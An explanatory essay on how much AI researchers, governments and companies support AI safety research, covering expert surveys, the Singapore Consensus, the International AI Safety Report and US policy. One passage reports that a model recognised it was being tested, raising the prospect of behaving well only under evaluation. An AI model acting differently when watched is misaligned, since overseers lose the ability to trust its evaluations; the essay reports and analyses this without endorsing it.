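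Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers. Even if answers about superintelligent or sentient AI, human disempowerment and unspecified "safety" were added to the first two categories, the total would be no more than 12%.

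This doesn't contradict the 70%, because a person can have only one greatest worry but can still be concerned about others. For example, fewer than 9% of O'Donovan's respondents named misinformation as their top worry, but in the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Many of the other worries also fall within safety research as AI Impacts defined it. In O'Donovan's results, 4.5% named bias and 3.8% named the "black box" problem, which interpretability research tries to solve. Someone with either worry has good reason to want more safety research.

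O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It is evidence against the view that AI researchers worry mainly about extinction, but the claim on FLI's myths page can be true even if extinction isn't their main worry.

### Who was asking, and how

O'Donovan and colleagues also criticised the 2023 survey itself. In their view, Grace and her co-authors treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and asking for the probability of extinction left little room for other ideas of risk. They added that an organisation focused on existential risk had run the survey.

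Others had made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tom Dietterich, who signed the 2015 letter, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because nobody had specified how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

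Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also guessed that senior people with full inboxes would be less likely to reply. Zhang and colleagues had found some support for this in 2019, when the people who answered their survey had lower productivity and citation scores than those who didn't.

Funding is another possible source of bias. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which belong to a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's existence. Grace responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to encourage more of them to reply.

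Grace also answered that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so sceptics weren't dropping out partway in large numbers. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

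In return, she criticised O'Donovan's survey for its 4% response rate, for leaving out 20% of the completed questionnaires, and for not making clear how the team chose whom to invite. The last complaint is out of date, because O'Donovan's team explained in a March 2026 paper that it drew names at random from people who had written papers in four AI-related categories.

Most of this argument is about the extinction estimates. The question about safety research didn't require respondents to assume that superhuman machines will exist, so Dietterich's objection doesn't apply to it. But Grace mostly checked the extinction answers for bias too, and people who have just estimated the odds of human extinction may be more likely to say that society should do more about safety.

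Non-response bias would have to be large to create a false majority. If 15% of the researchers invited reply and 70% of those who reply want more safety research, they make up 10.5% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.70). For total support to fall below half, the other 85% would have to add less than 39.5 points, which means that fewer than about 46% of them could agree, about 24 points below the figure for responders. A gap that large is possible, but a handful of enthusiasts couldn't cause it, and only about one respondent in ten said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

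A better test would be for a team with no ties to AI Impacts to ask the same question. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues only partly meets this standard, because Zhang and Dafoe, who had answered Etzioni, also co-authored the 2016 survey, and an Open Philanthropy grant helped pay for the 2019 one. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. That is a similar sentiment, but it is little evidence of how much safety research people want.

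### Nothing newer on the same question

No published survey conducted in 2025 or 2026 appears to ask AI researchers about safety research itself. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they don't seem to have been published yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 international experts about which AI risks should come first, rather than about safety research.

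The latest figure for the share of AI researchers who want more safety research is from October 2023. It may be out of date, since the share rose by roughly 20 percentage points between the 2016 and 2019 surveys.

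## Who backs and who opposes safety research in 2025 and 2026

The survey figures end in October 2023. The actions of people and institutions since then provide a newer but less precise test of FLI's claim, because a government can fund safety research while avoiding the word "safety", and a company can praise the research without spending much on it.

### The Singapore Consensus

The closest thing to a successor to the 2015 priorities document is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research problems from a conference on 26 April 2025. It reports more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea and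 Singapore. A second conference, in May 2026, had participants from 13 countries, and people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the updated list in July.

The participants agreed on the list by commenting on drafts. In 2025 a committee of eight wrote a first draft from existing research agendas, sent it to everyone attending, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken feedback. The 2026 update followed the same process. Such a process is a good way to find out what a varied group will accept, but it doesn't measure how strongly anyone supports each item. The 2025 participants also spoke only for themselves, so a Meta employee's participation did not commit Meta to anything.

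FLI was involved in both editions. Tegmark and Stuart Russell sat on the committee each time, and six other people from FLI worked on the 2026 edition. The meetings were also explicitly about AI safety, so researchers who think the subject is a waste of time had little reason to attend. The Puerto Rico conference had the same weakness as evidence, but the Singapore group came from a much wider range of countries and employers and had another ten years of research to draw on.

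The list is narrower than the 2015 one. Song and colleagues kept to technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and agents that can do many kinds of task. They divided it into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. Policy research and self-driving cars are out of scope, so the list has little on the legal questions about car accidents that the 2015 one covered.

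Some of the questions that looked most speculative in 2015 are now everyday problems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that when the testing group Apollo Research examined the model Claude 4.6, the model often said it was being tested. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, so Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Developers also now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and the 2026 list includes research on how people can check those supervisors.

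This is closer to the narrow field of existential safety than anything the 2015 signatures could show. Both editions include research on loss of control, but the 2026 edition also covers cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users in harmful beliefs, so an engineer could contribute to it without fearing human extinction.

Its contributors also wanted more than the "modest investment" on the myths page. They argued that spending on AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and called for more public and private money. This is the second of the four proposals, more safety research than now, though people at a safety conference could be expected to support it. They also conceded a point that critics could use, that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, so new research will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to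 apply what they already know.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have backed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It is part of a regular review of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, that world leaders requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations.

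Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel that commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Bengio and colleagues. China and India nominated members, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions and declined to back the final one. It isn't clear whether American officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general.

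The Singapore papers describe the first report as "backed by 33 governments" and the series in 2026 as backed by 29. The earlier figure may have included international organisations, since 29 nations and three such organisations make 32. If so, the number of countries fell by one rather than four.

"Backed" is also a strong word for what the governments did. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the text does not necessarily represent any government's views. A government that nominates a reviewer shows that it considers the subject worth a reviewer's time. This is weak support for some safety research, and it doesn't show whether that government would treat extinction as a global priority or slow AI down.

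The individual advisers are stronger evidence because they include Tom Dietterich, who had found the 2023 survey too focused on doom, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Both men can think a careful review of AI safety is worth doing without accepting the case for extinction risk.

### Has the money followed?

Researchers in the field think there is too little safety research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Expert Survey* that funding for AI reliability and security research had grown but remained "inadequate relative to the scale and urgency of the problem". They give this as background, not as a finding of their study.

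Their survey also bears on whether more money would achieve anything. They asked specialists to rate 105 research areas on two statements. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a score of 4 or more out of 5 on both.

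This partly supports a premise that FLI's insurance argument leaves out, which is that the research works. But O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who publish in these areas, and only about a tenth of the 515 they invited took part. The top-ranked area was placed there on the basis of three or four ratings. Progress on a research problem also does not necessarily lower the risk of disaster. Eight areas, including some research on how models reason internally, scored high on importance but too low on what $10 million could achieve.

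A fair test of whether approval of safety research has led to funding would compare spending on safety with spending on AI as a whole. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues expected AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of one of the world's thirty largest economies. They gave no matching total for safety, so their statement that capabilities outpace it is a judgement rather than a measured ratio. Any such ratio would also depend on what counts as safety research, since a company that makes its chatbot more reliable could count the cost as either safety research or product development.

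### The US government avoids the word but wants the research

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept much of the institute's work. CAISI would test AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for hidden malicious behaviour in them.

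Carvao (2025) saw the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. The list of duties supports MacKenzie on testing, but Carvao has a point about priorities, because Lutnick did not name loss of control among the risks.

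Safety research returned under different terms in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and it recommends a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attack (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, unofficial copy from AGORA). All three would count as safety research in Singapore. The White House said it wanted this research because the military and other agencies can't make full use of systems they can't predict.

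The plan did not fund any of this. The passage names no sum, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the plan's key proposals were "just that". But the government acted on this proposal when the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), working with CAISI, set up a programme called AI Forge. DARPA (2026) drew its research questions partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies. NSF says the control part includes groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is very close to what Russell asked for in 2015.

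The amounts look small. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grant-search company's blog, puts the awards at $750,000 to $3 million per project and the number of research challenges at 15. If the agencies paid for one project per challenge at the top rate, the total would be $45 million. That is less than 1% of the $5 billion the U.S. government pledged in July 2026 to boost the use of AI in scientific research, as reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

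The US government became somewhat more supportive of AI safety work in 2026. In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and updated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured fast innovation without guardrails.

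By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to answer informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Unpublished research is of limited use to scientists outside government. But neglecting research or controlling it politically is different from believing it shouldn't happen, and AI Forge is hard to reconcile with that belief.

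### The dispute with AI ethics researchers

The most serious intellectual opposition comes from people who also study the harms of AI. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) described the quarrel between "Ethics", which focuses on harms such as biased decisions and mistreated workers, and "Alignment", which focuses on AI escaping human control. They stressed that both labels are stereotypes and that many researchers fit neither.

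The Ethics side objects partly that money, students and regulators' attention go to speculative disasters at the expense of people whom AI is already hurting. Critics add that the Alignment community is small, wealthy and mostly male, and so is badly placed to decide which risks matter to humanity. People on the Alignment side dispute that they have more resources, and some doubt that one kind of work takes money from the other. They also reply that if an uncontrollable AI is coming, fixing only today's algorithms would not prevent disaster.

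Bristow and colleagues traced much of this to one disagreement. Alignment researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think this is impossible, or that the chance of it is negligible for the foreseeable future. FLI's insurance argument requires only that the risk be "non-negligible", but people who think it is negligible have no reason to insure against it, however little that costs.

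That person rejects only the narrow field. The two sides support many of the same policies, and both want developers to assess their systems' effects before harm occurs. A broad enough definition of safety research also includes research on bias. Bristow and colleagues noted that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

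The International AI Safety Report gives some support to the worry about lost attention. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues dropped these as separate subjects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and pointed to a new UN scientific panel as one place for the wider concerns. This may be a sensible division of labour, but an ethics researcher could reasonably see it as the displacement that critics predicted.

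### Company interests and faster AI

Some also suspect that talk of catastrophe benefits the companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from what they are doing now and toward future machines. Bristow and colleagues reported the complaint that some firms punished employees for raising present harms and later embraced, or at least paid lip service to, the concerns of Alignment.

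A company's motive doesn't make its research wrong, and aircraft makers also profit from safe aircraft. The stronger version of the objection is that companies will pay for safety work that helps sales and neglect the rest. Their conduct gives this some support. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, but by July 2026 FLI was reporting that the largest firms had weakened key commitments. FLI rated Anthropic highest, with a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI campaigns against these companies' plans, so its grades are not neutral, but a critic of industry influence is unlikely to dispute them. The objection is a reason to fund safety research independently rather than to do less of it.

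Other critics worry that safety research makes AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The method began partly as alignment research and then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Someone who wants AI to slow down might therefore see some safety research as counterproductive.

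The US government treats the same effect as a benefit. DARPA's *AI Forge* presents research on interpretability, control and robustness as a way to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The Singapore contributors likewise argued that work on reliable agents helps innovation as much as it protects people. Song and colleagues defined safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which leaves room for the same research to do both.

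How much this matters depends on the project. A test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does little to improve the model, whereas a better way to make agents follow instructions immediately makes them more useful. The objection is a reason to choose projects carefully, and it is most persuasive to people who already want a slowdown.

### FLI and the fight over slowing down

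The third and fourth proposals have divided people much more openly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the 2023 statement.

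FLI had gone further two months earlier. In a March 2023 letter, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who work on AI's present harms and thought the letter gave too much weight to speculative ones.

In 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. FLI reports 134,015 signatures for this statement, almost twelve times as many as for the 2015 letter. Only 35% of the researchers in the 2023 survey preferred slower progress, so here too, a large number of signatures is not good evidence that experts agree.

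In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's myths page was still up, and FLI had not withdrawn its earlier position against impeding AI. The pause it proposed in 2023 would certainly have impeded the technology, though FLI could argue that a ban on superintelligence leaves most AI alone, and that reaching the scientific consensus it asks for would take a great deal of safety research. A reader of the myths page today finds an argument for research from an organisation that now also wants a ban, and may well suspect that supporting the research means helping to bring about the ban.

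In practice, people treat support for safety research as separate from support for restricting AI. Tegmark sits on the Singapore committee, and staff from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind contribute to the same list of research priorities while their employers build the systems that FLI wants to restrict.

The latest argument is about how fast AI should be developed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In his November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei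 opposes a general pause, so his proposal is milder than what FLI asked for in 2023.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry leader was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage. Such rules could favour Anthropic, because a large company can absorb the cost of testing and delay more easily than a small rival. But they would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, a power the company would be unlikely to request purely out of self-interest.

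Sacks was attacking legislation, not research. He and two others wrote the 2025 Action Plan, which recommended the government's programme on interpretability, control and robustness.
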